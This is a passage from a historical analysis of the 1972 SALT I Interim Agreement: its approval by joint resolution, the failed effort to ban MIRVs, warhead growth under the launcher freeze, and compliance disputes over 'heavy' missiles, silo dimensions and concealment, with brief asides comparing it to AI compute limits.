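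Under Article VIII, the waiting period would end when the two governments exchanged their acceptances of the Interim Agreement, which they had to do at the same time as they exchanged ratifications of the ABM Treaty. The Senate had approved the treaty earlier that summer, but the treaty did not take effect until the Interim Agreement was ready too. This kept the two agreements linked, as Kissinger had insisted in 1971.

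### Did the route lower the bar?

On paper, a joint resolution is easier to get through the Senate than a treaty. With all 100 senators voting, a treaty needs 67 votes and a joint resolution needs 51. A president who expects to fall short of two-thirds can therefore gain a great deal by calling a commitment an executive agreement.

In 1972 the difference was small. In those days the Senate could end a debate only by a two-thirds vote, so a determined third of the senators could have held up the joint resolution much as they could have defeated a treaty. The motion to end the debate passed with 76 of 91 votes. The agreement itself then received 88 votes out of 90, the same result that Senator Clifford Hansen gave for the ABM Treaty. It would almost certainly have passed as a treaty. (The route is worth more to a president now, because since 1975 the Senate has needed only 60 votes to end most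 debates.)

The joint resolution didn't save time either. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty first, while the joint resolution needed two votes in the House and waited for weeks in the Senate. The stronger argument for using a joint resolution is that it involved the House. Both houses vote on the military budget, and both had now voted for the limits by very large margins.

Approval by ordinary law also drew a constitutional objection. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that the Constitution's treaty procedure is exclusive, so such a law cannot replace the Senate's two-thirds vote. The Justice Department took the opposite view in its 1996 opinion and called the constitutionality of agreements approved this way "firmly established". It cited Supreme Court decisions and a long history that included the annexations of Texas and Hawaii. It also cited the 1961 Act and the Interim Agreement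 as evidence that Congress had accepted the method for arms control.

Senators worried about presidents avoiding the treaty procedure. At a hearing in the mid-1970s, they considered a resolution that would have let the Senate declare that an executive agreement should have come to it as a treaty. Any senator could then have raised a procedural objection to legislation paying for the agreement.

But Matheson's 1988 memorandum noted that, "with one exception", the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had all gone to the Senate as treaties. The exception was evidently the Interim Agreement, and even that depended on a treaty. Because Article VIII linked it to the ABM Treaty, a third of the senators could have stopped the freeze by rejecting that treaty. A freeze that Congress approved by joint resolution alone, without a linked treaty, would not have had that check.

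## Did the freeze slow the arms race or move it to warheads?

The Interim Agreement left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did. In the summer of 1969, before the talks opened, Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned Nixon's National Security Council that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces how the United States and the Soviet Union came to leave out MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets.

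Besides adding warheads, MIRVs increased the incentive to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos. An attacker has to use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it gains little by firing first. If each missile carries three accurate warheads, the attacker can aim a warhead at every silo using 334 missiles and still have 666 left. In a crisis, each side then has reason to fire first and to fear that the other will.

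### A short time for a ban

President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Officials justified it as a way to get through Soviet missile defences, because several warheads are harder to intercept than one. It was also a cheap way to add firepower. The first test flight took place on 16 August 1968.

Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. According to Kieninger, American intelligence concluded in July 1968 that it could detect MIRV flight tests but could not later tell a missile with MIRVs from one without. A MIRV ban was therefore practical only until one side had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them.

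The State Department reached a similar conclusion in a memorandum of 13 March 1970, held in the National Security Archive. Verifying a ban only on MIRV deployment would require random inspections of missile warheads, which "would almost certainly not be negotiable". The department still favoured banning MIRVs, but verification would have to rely on a second ban, on some activity the other side could observe.

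When the arms talks opened in November 1969, there was little time left to stop MIRVs before the United States finished testing them. By June of that year it had carried out seven tests of ICBMs with MIRVs and had scheduled 21 more for the next twelve months. It finished testing in the summer of 1970. In *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, Raymond Garthoff, chief of staff of the American delegation, regrets the year the talks lost after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. During that year, he writes, the United States developed MIRVs it could deploy, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

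Several people tried to stop the MIRV tests. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium, but Kissinger advised Nixon that this would limit his options. Smith suggested a wider freeze, "Stop Where We Are", to halt new ICBM launchers, missile defences and MIRVs. His agency had calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the American Minuteman force. Safeguard, with a few hundred interceptors, would be little help against that many. Two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's idea, and in June Defence Secretary Laird agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest.

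The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Pentagon planners also doubted they could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences, and wanted MIRVs in case those defences proved better than expected. By September, Laird had come to oppose a ban. Nixon forbade Smith to offer "Stop Where We Are" to the Soviet delegation, and in October he and Kissinger spoke of MIRVs as the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Neither delegation raised MIRVs in the first round of talks at Helsinki.

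### The two offers of 1970

Many in Congress still wanted a ban, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke that called for suspending the deployment of new strategic weapons. When the talks resumed in Vienna in April 1970, the United States put forward two alternative agreements, according to Van Cleave. One would have reduced the number of missiles, and the other included a ban on MIRVs. The Soviet delegation replied with its own version of a ban. Kieninger describes the terms as follows:

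| | American offer | Soviet offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government proposed a ban that left it free to do the work it most needed. The United States had nearly finished testing, so a test ban would hardly have limited its own program while preventing the Soviet Union from developing a reliable MIRV. American factories could have kept making and storing MIRVs. The Soviet Union did not begin its own MIRV tests until 1973, and its proposal, which banned production but allowed testing, would have let it catch up. A production ban was also very hard to check, because the work takes place indoors.

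American officials later blamed Moscow for the failure. In briefing notes for the Moscow summit, they argued that the United States had offered to ban the activities that were easiest to verify, and that the Soviet Union had refused the inspections its own proposed ban required. But the State Department, Smith's agency and Kissinger's scientific advisers all thought American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without on-site inspections. So did an advisory committee led by John McCloy. McCloy wrote to Nixon in June 1970, warning that people could fairly call the American offer unreasonable and that the talks were heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition".

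Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse. This is probably right, given how determined Nixon was to keep MIRVs. He may also have seen the demand as something to trade. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from 1969, he tells his advisers to raise on-site inspection, "and if you give it away get something for it". The United States never traded it for a MIRV ban. It is uncertain whether a better American offer would have succeeded, because the Soviet offer was just as self-serving.

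By late summer the Americans had finished testing, so a test ban would have restrained only the Soviet Union. That December, according to Garrity and Mahan, some officials and outside experts were still arguing for a complete ban on testing and deployment. One more chance perhaps came in July 1971, when Semenov asked Smith about banning all missile defences. Such a ban would have removed the official reason for having MIRVs. Smith wanted to pursue it, but Nixon was unwilling to return to "the realm of comprehensive agreements".

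### Kissinger's second thoughts

Kissinger began to worry about MIRVs once the Soviet Union was close to having them. In a memorandum of about April 1973, Kissinger gave Nixon three ways to limit them:

- A total freeze. The Soviet Union would have no MIRVs, while the United States would stop adding its own and give up the new Trident submarine.
- A ban on MIRVs for heavy ICBMs, with equal numbers allowed on light ones.
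- A freeze on MIRVs for ICBMs only. The Soviet Union would have none on land but would keep its lead in launchers.

In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to accept a freeze that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles, and Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger privately told James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with MIRVs in 1974.

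On 3 December 1974, shortly after President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed in outline to limit each side to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, Kissinger told reporters in a background briefing, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He was referring to 1969 and 1970. In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon describes the remark as the closest Kissinger came to second-guessing his record on arms control.

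In Arms Control Wonk (2016), Krepon called such laments "lacking in candor". He has a point, because Kissinger had plenty of warning. A June 1969 memorandum gave him the forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads. That same month, he regarded the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme as a "massive problem", mainly because they strengthened the case for a ban he was trying to prevent. A decade later he joined those calling for missiles with fewer warheads, according to *Kissinger the Revisionist*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

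### How many warheads could fit under the freeze?

The United States planned to replace 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles with Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. This is consistent with the gain of about 1,000 warheads in the briefing notes. According to the notes, converting the rest of the force would provide nearly 1,000 more. The navy was converting 31 of its 41 missile submarines to Poseidon. These 31 submarines had 16 tubes each, or 496 in all, and each Poseidon missile carried about ten warheads.

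| | Missiles replaced | Warheads before | Warheads after | Warheads added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 | 1,100 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 | 4,464 |
| Total | 1,046 | 1,046 | 6,610 | 5,564 |

The United States could therefore add some 5,500 warheads without building any new silos or submarine tubes. That is more than twice the number of launchers the Soviet Union had. The 5,500 figure counts each older Polaris submarine missile as one warhead, although many carried three, all aimed at the same target. Counting those warheads separately would reduce the gain by up to about 1,000.

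According to the briefing notes, the navy could put another 1,500 to 2,000 warheads on its submarines if it accepted a shorter missile range.

Totals for the two countries are harder to compare because people counted different things. *American National Security Policy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lists the re-entry vehicles on each side's missiles in about 1970. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, gave much higher figures in a letter to Ronald Reagan. Kieninger cites the letter but doesn't explain how Haig counted. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations.

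| | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads | How the warheads were counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1970 | 1,706 | 1,874 | 1,709 | 1,709 | Re-entry vehicles on missiles, from the MIT slides |
| June 1972 | 1,710 | 5,900 | 2,358 | 3,700 | Haig's totals, from Kieninger; basis unknown |
| End of 1977 | 1,710 | 7,300 | 2,358 | 4,400 | Calculated, missiles only |
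| End of 1981 | 1,710 | 7,300 | 2,358 | 6,400 | Calculated, missiles only |

The calculated rows keep launchers at their 1972 totals. The American warhead figure assumes that the United States had completed the conversions and put one warhead on each missile it had not converted. The Soviet figure starts with one warhead per launcher and adds 500 a year, Kieninger's figure for the growth of the Soviet ICBM force, from the beginning of 1974. It leaves out MIRVs on Soviet submarines, so the 1981 total is probably too low. The American total for 1981 is also approximate, because the navy was by then retiring its last Polaris submarines and introducing Trident missiles.

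Haig's numbers do not quite match the others. His American total looks too high for June 1972, because it is about four-fifths of what the completed programme would provide and much of the conversion still lay ahead. He may have included warheads that the services had not yet fitted, or weapons on bombers. Cameron gives a different figure, about 3,200 American MIRVs after 1977, which is less than half the total from the planned conversions and closer to the size of the American lead.

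American forecasts of Soviet growth could also be far too high. Kieninger mentions intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Adding 500 a year, the Soviet Union would have had little more than half that number.

### Did the freeze cause the growth?

Most of the growth up to 1977 came from MIRV programmes that began before the agreement, so it does not support Kieninger's argument that the agreement "spurred the arms race" and forced Nixon to put more money into strategic weapons. Johnson had approved the American MIRV programme seven years before the Moscow summit, and Minuteman III and Poseidon were both in service by May 1972. The CIA had found signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969. The Soviet missiles that flew with MIRVs in 1973 must have been in development well before the summit, since engineers could hardly have designed them in a year.

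Kieninger's argument is stronger for the next generation of American weapons. Laird and the Joint Chiefs told Congress that they could accept the agreements only alongside vigorous research, modernisation, and money for the B-1 bomber and the submarine that became Trident. Nixon also continued studies for the MX, a new ICBM. Cameron finds that Nixon pursued these programmes partly to win over the Defence Department and his conservative supporters.

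Officials also hoped to use the new weapons as bargaining chips. In the briefing notes, they expected Moscow to take the next talks more seriously because the American programmes would be nearly ready. The Trident submarine was not due until the 1980s, and they thought 1978 or 1979 was the earliest possible date. The Interim Agreement probably made it easier to get money for Trident, but the programme already existed.

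A bargaining chip works only if a government is prepared to give it up. In April 1974 Kissinger considered offering to end the B-1 or Trident programme in return for Soviet concessions, but he traded away neither. President Jimmy Carter later cancelled the B-1 unilaterally. None of these programmes could have added warheads before the agreement expired in October 1977. Any assessment of the deal should include their cost, but also the extra $15 billion a year that Nixon had talked of spending if there were no deal.

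A limit on launchers might still have made MIRVs more attractive. A country that cannot build more silos can put more warheads in the ones it has, much as AI developers under a compute cap could look for better algorithms. At a 1972 hearing, Jackson asked Van Cleave whether replacing the SS-9 and SS-11 with new missiles could take up virtually all of the Soviet Union's ICBM production capacity. Van Cleave thought it could, so Soviet missile factories could have stayed busy without new silos. But he also thought Moscow would probably have replaced the missiles even without an agreement.

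The United States had justified MIRVs by pointing to Soviet missile defences, but it continued the programme after the ABM Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 launchers at each. Washington could have cut the programme back if those defences had been the real reason for it. In Krepon's words, the arms race "didn't skip a beat". Garthoff writes that the ABM Treaty failed to dampen the growth of offensive forces, especially because the two countries had left MIRVs unlimited. MIRVs offered cheap firepower and a lead over the Soviet Union, which were reasons enough to continue with or without a freeze on launchers.

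### What would Moscow have built without it?

Defenders of the agreement pointed to the launchers that the Soviet Union did not build. Laird told senators that the agreement had slowed the momentum of Soviet missile deployments. *Getting Ready for SALT*, an American speech about SALT II, describes Soviet increases of several hundred launchers a year for the ten years before the freeze. The American totals, however, matched force levels that the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks, as Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out.

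Marshall Wright, the deputy assistant secretary for congressional relations, warned Haig the day before the signing that this argument would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans. He predicted that the rest would ask why the United States had no programme of its own if it needed one.

How much the freeze achieved depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it. In his testimony, Van Cleave compared the new official forecasts with forecasts from earlier Defence Department reports, which he extended to 1977 at the existing rate of eight submarines a year.

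| Forecast or limit for 1977 | Soviet ICBM launchers | Modern Soviet missile submarines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official forecast without an agreement, summer 1972 | About 2,600 | More than 90 |
| Briefing notes, without an agreement, May 1972 | No figure | 80–85 |
| Defence Department report of 1972, extended | Little or no growth | About 69 |
| Defence Department report of 1971, extended | Little or no growth | 66 |
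| Limit under the Interim Agreement | About 1,618 | 62 |

Under the official forecast, the agreement prevented about 1,000 ICBM launchers and nearly 30 submarines. The earlier forecasts imply that it prevented between four and seven submarines and perhaps no ICBMs. But Moscow also had to retire 210 older launchers to reach its full submarine allowance. If it would otherwise have kept them, the agreement reduced the Soviet total by about 300 launchers even under the earlier forecasts.

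The earlier forecasts deserve some extra weight because officials made them before they had an agreement to defend. But Van Cleave complained that American forecasters kept expecting the Soviet build-up to level off too soon, and he did not apply that complaint to these forecasts. The answer is therefore most likely between the two, and probably nearer the lower end, since the Defence Department thought in 1972 that the Soviet Union might already have finished building its current types of ICBM.

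Fewer launchers also meant fewer places to put MIRVs. The American forecast of 3,200 warheads had assumed 400 SS-9s, but the agreement held the Soviet Union to about 313 launchers for heavy missiles. At eight warheads each, those missiles could carry 2,504 warheads, about 700 fewer than the forecast but still enough to aim two at every Minuteman silo with 500 left over. The difference would be much larger if the Soviet Union would otherwise have built 1,000 more ICBMs, since even four warheads on each would have added 4,000.

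By 1979 critics could also compare the promises of 1972 with the results. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, who had predicted that a limit on the size of the Soviet force would probably slow its technical improvement. In 1974, however, the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of ICBM, three of them with MIRVs. Foster was clearly wrong, but the Soviet Union had stopped adding to its total number of launchers, which was the part of Laird's claim that the agreement could enforce.

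Smith had made a narrower prediction, telling senators he saw no possibility that the Soviet Union could destroy anything like 95 per cent of American ICBMs within five years. He was probably right, since an additional 2,000 warheads by the end of 1977 would have left the Soviet Union with little margin for unreliable missiles or poor accuracy.

### Who gained from the shift to warheads?

The American government wanted the competition to move to technology. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he believed the United States had a significant advantage. He also expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads for the next five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

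According to Cameron, the historian John Maurer considers this a success. In Maurer's view, Nixon used arms control to limit Soviet forces, used new weapons to compete where the United States was strongest, and calmed much of the hostility to strategic weapons that had followed the Vietnam War.

Cameron also sees a benefit for alliances. Better American weapons gave some reassurance to European allies, who worried that the United States might not defend them once the Soviet Union had caught up, and so gave them less reason to build their own nuclear forces. But he acknowledges that the military value of the technological lead was highly contestable, since each superpower could still destroy the other.

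Kieninger reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He calls the decision to keep MIRVs "self-defeating", because Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Once it had them, its larger missiles could carry more warheads than American ones. The speaker in *Getting Ready for SALT* also blames the failure to limit MIRVs for the growing threat to Minuteman. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose ideas had helped shape arms control, thought well of the 1972 agreements. But by 1985, Cameron reports, he was complaining that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected the technology that made a first strike easier.

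Garthoff judges that the Interim Agreement itself was "not significant as an arms control measure", although he credits the SALT process with showing that adversaries could agree on limits and with filling the gap until the deeper reductions of the 1990s. Van Cleave also thought the agreement restrained very little. He concluded that the United States should protect its missiles and build new weapons, whereas McCloy and Smith had wanted both countries to give up MIRVs.

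Maurer and Kieninger largely describe different periods. Kissinger's forecast held for the five years of the agreement, since the United States probably had nearly 3,000 more missile warheads than the Soviet Union at the end of 1977. By the end of 1981, the Soviet Union had reduced that lead to 900 or less without needing more launchers than it had in 1972.

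## How was compliance checked, and where did the wording fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union each checked compliance with the Interim Agreement by watching the other's silos and submarines from outside, without inspectors. Either could raise doubts with the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. This was enough to keep track of launchers. The worst problems came from words the two governments had never agreed how to define, above all "heavy" as applied to missiles.

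### Why launchers were easy to check

Around 1966, American officials planning for arms control shifted their focus from missiles to launchers because satellites could monitor launchers more easily. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, explained this to senators at a closed hearing in September 1979. The declassified transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

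A country can hide a missile in any building, but a silo is large, takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved. President Johnson's proposed 1964 freeze covered the missiles and aircraft themselves, so checking it would have required extensive inspections inside the Soviet Union. Moscow gave the inspections, rather than its weaker position, as its reason for refusing. Graybeal credited later improvements in American intelligence with making SALT I possible.

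The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* give an idea of what the satellites could detect. Intelligence officials reported that the Soviets were building two new types of silo in their missile fields. The officials inferred from the silos' sizes that one type was for a successor to the heavy SS-9 and the other for a successor to the lighter SS-11.

Submarines were somewhat harder to check. In 1975 the Soviet Union passed its baseline of 740 submarine launchers and had to start dismantling old ones in exchange. American analysts expected it to report six launchers above the baseline, but it reported 23, which they then checked and found correct. The Soviet Union was within the rules because it had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers, but the United States had needed a Soviet report to get the number right.

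Article V's ban on deliberate concealment had an exception. It did not require either country to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", in the words of the FAS copy. A shipyard that already kept its submarines under cover could therefore argue that it was free to continue. (Satellites can find a data centre but not see what its chips are computing, so a freeze on AI training would need other checks.)

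### The Commission in practice

The Americans expected disputes, and in the second week of the talks they proposed a forum for compliance questions, according to a White House paper in the Ford Library. The two governments established the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972, and it first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers at least twice a year. The Commission had no judge, so it could settle a question only if both governments accepted the answer.

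In Washington, intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, officials from several departments reviewed it, and the president decided whether to raise it. The United States raised its first compliance questions at a special session in early 1975, more than two and a half years after the signing.

Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, told the senators that compliance took up only a small part of the Commission's time. The Commission worked mostly on practical procedures, such as how to dismantle a silo. When compliance did come up, the Soviets insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received.

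The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought this privacy helped a great deal. He said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusation in public.

### What was a "heavy" missile?

The United States wanted Article II's ban on converting light-missile silos for heavy missiles in order to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos. American negotiators first tried to limit missile volume, but the Soviet delegation refused. The two sides then agreed not to enlarge their silos significantly, which was enough to stop an SS-9 from fitting into an SS-11 silo.

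This still left open which ICBMs counted as heavy. On the day of signing, the American delegation said it would consider any ICBM heavy if it had "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". The largest light ICBM was the SS-11, at about 69 cubic metres. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) adds that the United States had told the Soviets it would treat anything above 70 cubic metres as heavy.

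In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, roughly 45 per cent more than the SS-11. It later replaced SS-11s with SS-19s. By the American definition, Article II prohibited this conversion.

But Moscow had never accepted the American definition, and had said so before the signing. It had agreed not to put heavy missiles in light silos, and by its own understanding of "heavy" it was not doing so. The State Department acknowledged that the size of the SS-19 was not a violation in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the testimony. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute highly critical of Soviet conduct, also concluded that the new missiles had violated the spirit of SALT I as Americans defined it, "but not its letter".

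The American delegation should not have been surprised. During the talks, a Soviet adviser had told an American adviser that the next missile would be larger than the SS-11. Senator Charles Percy described it as halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal believed the Soviet delegation rejected a volume limit because it knew how big the SS-19 would be. He said the silo rule kept out the SS-9, but "no one should have dreamed" that it solved the problem of the SS-19.

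Congress had heard a more reassuring account in 1972, when Kissinger described the limit on silo size as a safeguard. After the SS-19 appeared, someone in Congress asked Graybeal whether it at least violated the agreement as officials had presented it. Graybeal answered that such presentations can explain a text but cannot change its meaning. He was right about the law, but legislators who had relied on those assurances had good reason to feel misled.

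The United States did not raise the SS-19 in the Commission until early 1975, nearly two years after the first test. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said his analysts could not at first measure the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem.

The Commission soon dropped the matter because the SALT II negotiators were working on the same definition. Graybeal thought the United States was likely to "buy the same horse twice" if both bodies negotiated it. According to papers for a National Security Council meeting of 25 July 1975 (Ford Library, 1975), there was a "breakthrough" when Moscow agreed to define a heavy missile.

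The definition appears in the SALT II treaty of June 1979, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A missile is heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. In practice that was the SS-19, which the United States had called heavy but accepted as light to get its definition.

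Even then, Senator John Glenn was uneasy because the United States had stated figures of 90,000 kilograms for launch weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw weight, and the Soviet side had not responded. McCrory explained that these were the limits the United States would apply to its own new missile, not agreed measurements of the SS-19. Glenn saw this as a repeat of 1972, and Graybeal warned the senators not to take Soviet silence for agreement.

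### Ten to fifteen per cent of what?

The rule on silos limited increases in their "dimensions" to 10–15 per cent, but the two sides did not specify whether a country could increase both depth and diameter by 15 per cent or only one of them.

The difference is large because a silo is roughly a cylinder. Its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter, so widening it adds much more space than deepening it by the same percentage. Increasing both by 15 per cent multiplies the volume by 1.15³, or about 1.52.

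| What grows | Extra silo volume at 10% | Extra silo volume at 15% | A 69 m³ missile enlarged in proportion (at 15%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth only | 10% | 15% | 79 m³ |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% | 91 m³ |
| Both | 33% | 52% | 105 m³ |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the new missile fills the same share of the silo as the old one. If so, a missile of about 100 cubic metres fits only if both dimensions of the silo can grow. But the SS-11 did not fill its silo, and engineers could use the spare room, so the calculation does not show that the Soviet Union broke the rule.

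A Ford Library record of a Ford administration meeting helps explain the loose wording. During the Moscow negotiations, Brezhnev agreed to no increase in silo dimensions. The next day Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, withdrew the offer. The two sides settled on allowing a 15 per cent increase, but never fully defined whether it applied "in all directions, or just in one".

Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the negotiating background clearly allowed a 15 per cent increase in only one silo dimension, or possibly in some combination of the two. The SALT II negotiators later replaced the limit on "dimensions" with a limit on volume. Article IV of the 1979 treaty let each side increase a silo's original internal volume by up to 32 per cent, by widening it, deepening it or both. Increasing the diameter alone by 15 per cent raises the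 volume by about 32 per cent, so the new rule was close to Nitze's reading.

Even a precise limit on silo size only loosely restricts missile size. Some new Soviet missiles used a "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before its engines ignite. This reduces the empty space needed around the missile, so a larger missile can fit in the same silo. The SS-19 did not use this method, but the new heavy missile that replaced the SS-9 did.

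### Silos, submarines and covers

In 1973 the United States saw that the Soviet Union was digging extra silos of a different design at its missile fields. There were about 150, according to the Heritage Foundation, and they had blow-away doors and suspension equipment like those of missile silos. If they were for missiles, they plainly violated Article I and would increase the Soviet ICBM force by about 9 per cent. The Soviet Union said they were hardened control centres, from which crews would launch the missiles in other silos. The United States accepted this after further discussion in 1975 and 1976 and more intelligence, and closed the case in early 1977.

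The late dismantling of old launchers was a clearer fault. Under procedures that took effect on 3 July 1974, a country had to finish dismantling an old launcher within four months after the replacement submarine began sea trials. The launcher had to be dismantled enough that restoring it would take longer than building a new one.

By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 launchers, but it had not finished 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States could raise the issue, promised to catch up by 1 June, and agreed not to send any more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had. According to the State Department's report, it kept both promises, but the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson claimed that the Soviets had lied in June and did not finish until October. The government kept part of Graybeal's reply to Anderson's column secret.

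Graybeal called the Soviet delay in scrapping obsolete missiles a "clear violation" of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of. The procedures were legally binding, but McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself, and McCrory left that question to the lawyers. The delay was a real breach, but it made little military difference.

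The exemption for current practices made concealment harder to judge. In 1974 the United States noticed substantially more concealment around Soviet weapons programmes and raised it with Moscow. Critics pointed to canvas covers over submarine yards, which the Soviet Union defended as a normal practice that predated SALT I. By early 1975 American analysts thought the concealment was no longer expanding. In early 1977 they saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. Moscow denied that the agreement applied, but took the net down.

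The most serious Soviet complaint was also about covers. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman silos during modernisation work, replacing earlier ones of 300 or 700 square feet. Four to 12 were up at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States said they protected the work from the weather. But the work included fitting missiles with MIRVs, and the shelters kept Moscow from observing it. The United States reduced the shelters by nearly half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate Soviet complaint.

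Moscow also asked about 177 American launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, some of which were largely intact. The United States had retired them all by the end of 1966 but had not destroyed them to the standard it later demanded of the Soviet Union. Buchheim said Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys". The United States supplied information about the sites, the discussion ended in mid-1975, and the SALT II treaty exempted the launchers.

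The other questions mostly concerned the ABM Treaty, which the same Commission oversaw:

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet reports that it had fully dismantled surplus ABM test launchers | US, after July 1974 | The US found the reports inaccurate but the launchers harmless, and asked for more care |
| New Soviet ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, October 1975 | US | Both sides recognised Kamchatka as an existing test range |
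| Incomplete dismantling of the American ABM site at Malmstrom | USSR, around 1975 | The US showed photographs from before and after the work |
| American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | USSR, 1975 | The US explained that it was for early warning, tracking and verification |
| Press reports about the Commission's private work | USSR, 1975 and 1978 | The two sides discussed privacy; the US defended informing its public |
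| New American early-warning radars | USSR, October 1978 | The US supplied technical details, and the Soviet side took note |

### When vague wording helped

A unilateral statement could also work against the country that made it. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. In April 1972 the United States stated its interpretation of this ban, which exempted radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. In 1973 and 1974 it saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system was tracking ballistic missiles. The Soviet side denied any prohibited testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement. The activity stopped soon after the United States complained, but Graybeal admitted that the American statement "may have hurt us".

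He thought some terms were better left imprecise. An exact limit on testing "in an ABM mode" might have invited Soviet engineers to design around it. Leaving "deliberate concealment" undefined let the United States object to new practices without revealing which signals its intelligence agencies relied on. This reasoning is sensible for rules about conduct, where a country may want room to complain, but it works less well for defining the thing being limited. "Heavy" was vague because Moscow was about to build a missile that a precise definition would have prohibited.

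### The commissioners and their critics

By 1979 the compliance record had become an issue in the fight over Senate approval of SALT II. Melvin Laird, who had defended the Interim Agreement as defence secretary in 1972, had since accused Moscow in Reader's Digest of having "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Senator Jake Garn's *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* listed the SS-19, the 41 late launchers and the 150 extra silos among its charges. It also claimed that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos by more than 15 per cent and that several administrations had deliberately kept evidence from the public.

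Graybeal told the senators that he knew of no Soviet violation of either 1972 agreement and that Laird had exaggerated considerably. Buchheim said in a written answer that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. He added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

Both men were defending a process they had run, and the administration wanted the treaty approved. But the Heritage Foundation, which had no such motive, supports them on several points. It reported that American intelligence had not found silos enlarged beyond 10–15 per cent. Garn claimed otherwise but gave no measurements. The Foundation also thought it implausible that Moscow would try to hide 150 new missiles in a programme too large to escape notice. The commissioners had the better case on whether the Soviet Union broke the terms of the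 Interim Agreement.

The critics were more persuasive about delay, because a practice that stops after a complaint may already have served its purpose. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had carried out more than a dozen of the disputed SA-5 radar tests before the United States objected, enough to collect the data it wanted.

Garn also pointed out that nobody could know how much the Soviets had hidden, "because we won't find the good ones". Graybeal answered that even undetected cheating delays a weapons programme, and that a country that cannot test a missile properly will have a less reliable one. Those drawbacks, plus some risk of discovery, would probably deter cheating on a scale that mattered, although they could not rule out smaller violations.

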